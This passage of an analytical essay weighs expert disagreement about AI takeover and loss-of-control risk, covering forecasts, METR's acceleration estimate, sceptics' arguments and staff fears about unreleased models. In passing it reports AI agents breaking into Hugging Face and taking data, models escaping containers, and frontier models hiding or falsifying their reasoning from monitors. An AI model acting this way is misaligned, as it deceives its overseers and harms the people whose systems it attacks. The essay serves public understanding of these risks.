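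0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3

To reach a coin flip over three years, the risk would then have to be about 25% in each of the next two:

1 − 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5

Nobody has a record of past takeovers from which to calculate such numbers, so they express one well-informed person's judgement.

### Forecasts that depend on one estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", uses more explicit methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

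Their biggest single piece of evidence was METR's October assessment of Anthropic, much of whose supporting evidence is not public. METR estimated that progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7, which matches taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale:

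2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The same calculation gives a factor between 1.2 and 2.4 for that range. At the low end, AI is a useful assistant to researchers, and at the high end it contributes more than they do.

Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The forecasters concluded that the model was wrong, but could not establish why.

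Their record gives some reason for caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the expected date of fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change, and the sharp revision followed in November. They deserve credit for publishing their errors and responding to evidence, but a forecast that changes this much in a quarter could easily change again.

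Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that AI could improve itself beyond human control. In ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), he points to shortages of chips and good data, and says he has not seen a compelling argument for how an existential catastrophe could happen. Das spoke in September, before METR published its estimate. If progress has doubled in speed, the chip shortage has not prevented an acceleration, although it could still limit how far one goes. Das finds it more plausible that AI will help a malicious person cause harm on an unprecedented scale, so his doubts are mainly about loss of control.

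### The case that institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as if it were a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They considered it a normal technology, a category that can include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

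Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, as the three launched a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The 2025 essay had already allowed for transformative AI. Taking automated research seriously is a bigger concession, because a system that improves itself would be much closer to the autonomous entity they had argued against, though they still do not predict one.

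Kapoor and colleagues kept their central claim that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask next how trials could become faster and more efficient. For risks, they put the most weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning the models and keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough.

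They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are not strong evidence against this view, because a computer can check a proof. But this was a first round of tests, which the team plans to repeat with newer models.

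This position is weak because institutions slow some uses of AI far more than others. Criminals can attack a hospital without the kind of approval the hospital needs to use a new drug. In cybersecurity, slow institutions mostly hold back the defenders. The argument applies better to biological weapons, because an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. It applies less well to agents that exceed their instructions, because the harm can start inside an AI company before anyone else has adopted the model.

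Resilience also takes time to build, so Kapoor and colleagues share some common ground with Amodei. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

### The case that alarm serves the companies

At a briefing in September, the Spanish computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras said he saw the warnings as marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility", according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

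He argued that attributing human capabilities to a model impresses investors and customers by making it look more advanced and autonomous than it is. Emily Bender, a linguist, traces the problem to the name of the field. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the term, which John McCarthy coined in a grant proposal to hold together diverse research problems, as a marketing device from the start. López de Mántaras would prefer more specific and controllable systems, and distinguishes general chatbots from tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

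Critics say the warnings distract from existing harms and help developers shirk responsibility. A legislature that spends its time on the risk of extinction has less time for fraud and fake sexual images, which already hurt people. Calling a model "rogue" can also make its developer seem less responsible, even if the developer's staff switched off safeguards or connected the model to the internet by mistake.

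The other two speakers at the briefing emphasized other concerns. Senén Barro, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for claims that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but thought that AI's abilities clearly justified concern about cybersecurity and weak regulation. In his view, it is the leading companies that are getting out of hand. Nuria Oliver, director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, considered current tools already dangerous because they can behave in harmful ways that nobody foresaw.

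The charge that worrying about loss of control distracts from present harms was more persuasive when loss of control was only a scenario. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took a real company's data, so investigating that attack addresses a present harm as well as a possible future one. Dismissing AI's abilities also has a political downside. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and has therefore ceded the debate to the right.

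### What the companies gain and what they give up

AI companies do benefit from some of these warnings. In June, when Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to secure its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds every company protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf mainly objects to the industry regulating itself, and that objection would hold even if Amodei's concern were entirely sincere.

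Some of the companies' other decisions look more costly. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, or about 13 weeks, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it:

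6 / 13 ≈ 46%

These costs are hard to verify because outsiders don't know what the schedule would otherwise have been. Some of the measures also help the business. Theft of a model's weights would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger to the public, and declaring a model too dangerous to release brings a lot of free publicity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He also calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Marketing doesn't easily explain why people like Mowshowitz think the companies are not worried enough.

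Even if marketing were the companies' only motive, it would not show that the danger is imaginary. By Bayes' rule, a warning should change a listener's belief as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If a company would warn about it 90% of the time whether or not it was real, the listener should stay at 10% after hearing the warning. If the company would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 45% of the time when it was not, the listener should move up to about 18%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to give it when the danger is not real.

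The companies' critics have interests too. Matthew Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that science-fiction scenarios spread fear without suggesting realistic policies. He may be right despite his stake in the matter. He also accepts that models breaking out of their containers is plausible and already happening.

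Evidence the companies did not choose to release is more useful than guesses about anyone's motives. For example, Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did, and AISI, which has no model to sell, ran the Zero Energy test.

### Staff who distrust unreleased models

Employees may know things that the public does not. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. The debate is over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

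OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which the Hugging Face breach had already shown.

The report is better evidence that the concern is sincere than that it is correct. Several sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, a message that a marketing department would be unlikely to want to spread. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, went further and resigned from Anthropic in September. But Mills' sources were anonymous, worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a small or a large share of the staff. Outsiders also cannot examine the models.

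This difference in access probably explains part of the wider disagreement. Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that one research run at Anthropic generated 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most expensive consumer plan allows in that time. The run also used a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Staff may see a danger earlier than everyone else, or they may generalise too readily from systems that most of the world will not use for another year or two.

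### A British forecast from 2023

In October 2023, the UK Government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* judged that by 2025 the technology was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". One passage gives the period as the next 18 months, which would have ended in about April 2025, so the forecast can now be checked.

The main judgement holds up well for that period. The forecasters expected digital risks such as fraud and impersonation to be the most likely and most harmful, and a few months later fraudsters used a fake video call to defraud Arup. They thought generative AI was unlikely to automate hacking completely by 2025. Even in the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed late that year, people made the important decisions. The forecasters also expected the need for physical supplies to remain an obstacle to sophisticated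 physical attacks, and no public evidence from the period contradicts this.

Another prediction is harder to judge. The forecasters considered it almost certain that AI would let less sophisticated people carry out attacks they previously couldn't. Voice cloning fits the prediction, but the biological trials of 2024 showed no clear benefit from using a model.

The forecast also allowed for surprises, including some from the unpredictability of AI systems themselves. That was sensible, but so general that almost any surprise would have confirmed it. It did not describe agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. The known cases of that kind date from 2026, so they don't make the forecast wrong, but they make it a poor guide to the present and outdated as evidence that AI only enlarges old risks.

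The forecast's list of risks included prompt injection, which IBM's atlas classes as new. Prompt injection is a counterexample to the forecast if a new vulnerability counts as a "wholly new" risk, but not if only a new kind of harm counts.

### What divides the camps

Experts disagree partly because they use "new" differently, though this explains less of the disagreement than the wording of the debate suggests. Criminals have run botnets for decades, so a security engineer could call the botnet Amodei fears a familiar threat. Amodei could reply that no criminal would control it. They would be describing the same event, and could still agree on how likely it was and what to do about it.

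The camps also agree more than they seem to about who is responsible. Barro blames the companies, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. They disagree more about whether the people who build AI can be trusted to set their own limits.

They disagree more deeply about how much evidence is enough. Amodei treats a small incident as a warning of a much larger one, and wants to act before the larger one is possible. Das wants to see a convincing path from today's systems to the catastrophe. Das's standard screens out vague fears, but it could delay action until very late if the path depends on abilities that no system has yet. Amodei's standard gives earlier warning, but it slows useful research because of dangers that may never materialise. Someone who thinks a catastrophe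 would be irreversible has a good reason to accept more false alarms.

The largest difference is over predictions, and the most dramatic of these are difficult to test soon. Christiano's 10% risk for the coming year means a 90% chance that no takeover happens. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% expects a quiet year with a probability of 99.9%. A quiet year would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only

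0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

Smaller predictions will provide better tests. If expert reviewers begin to accept research papers that AI agents write, Kapoor and colleagues will lose some of their best evidence that AI struggles with open-ended work. If no AI can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and the companies have not deliberately slowed down, that will count heavily against the AI Futures Project's forecast.
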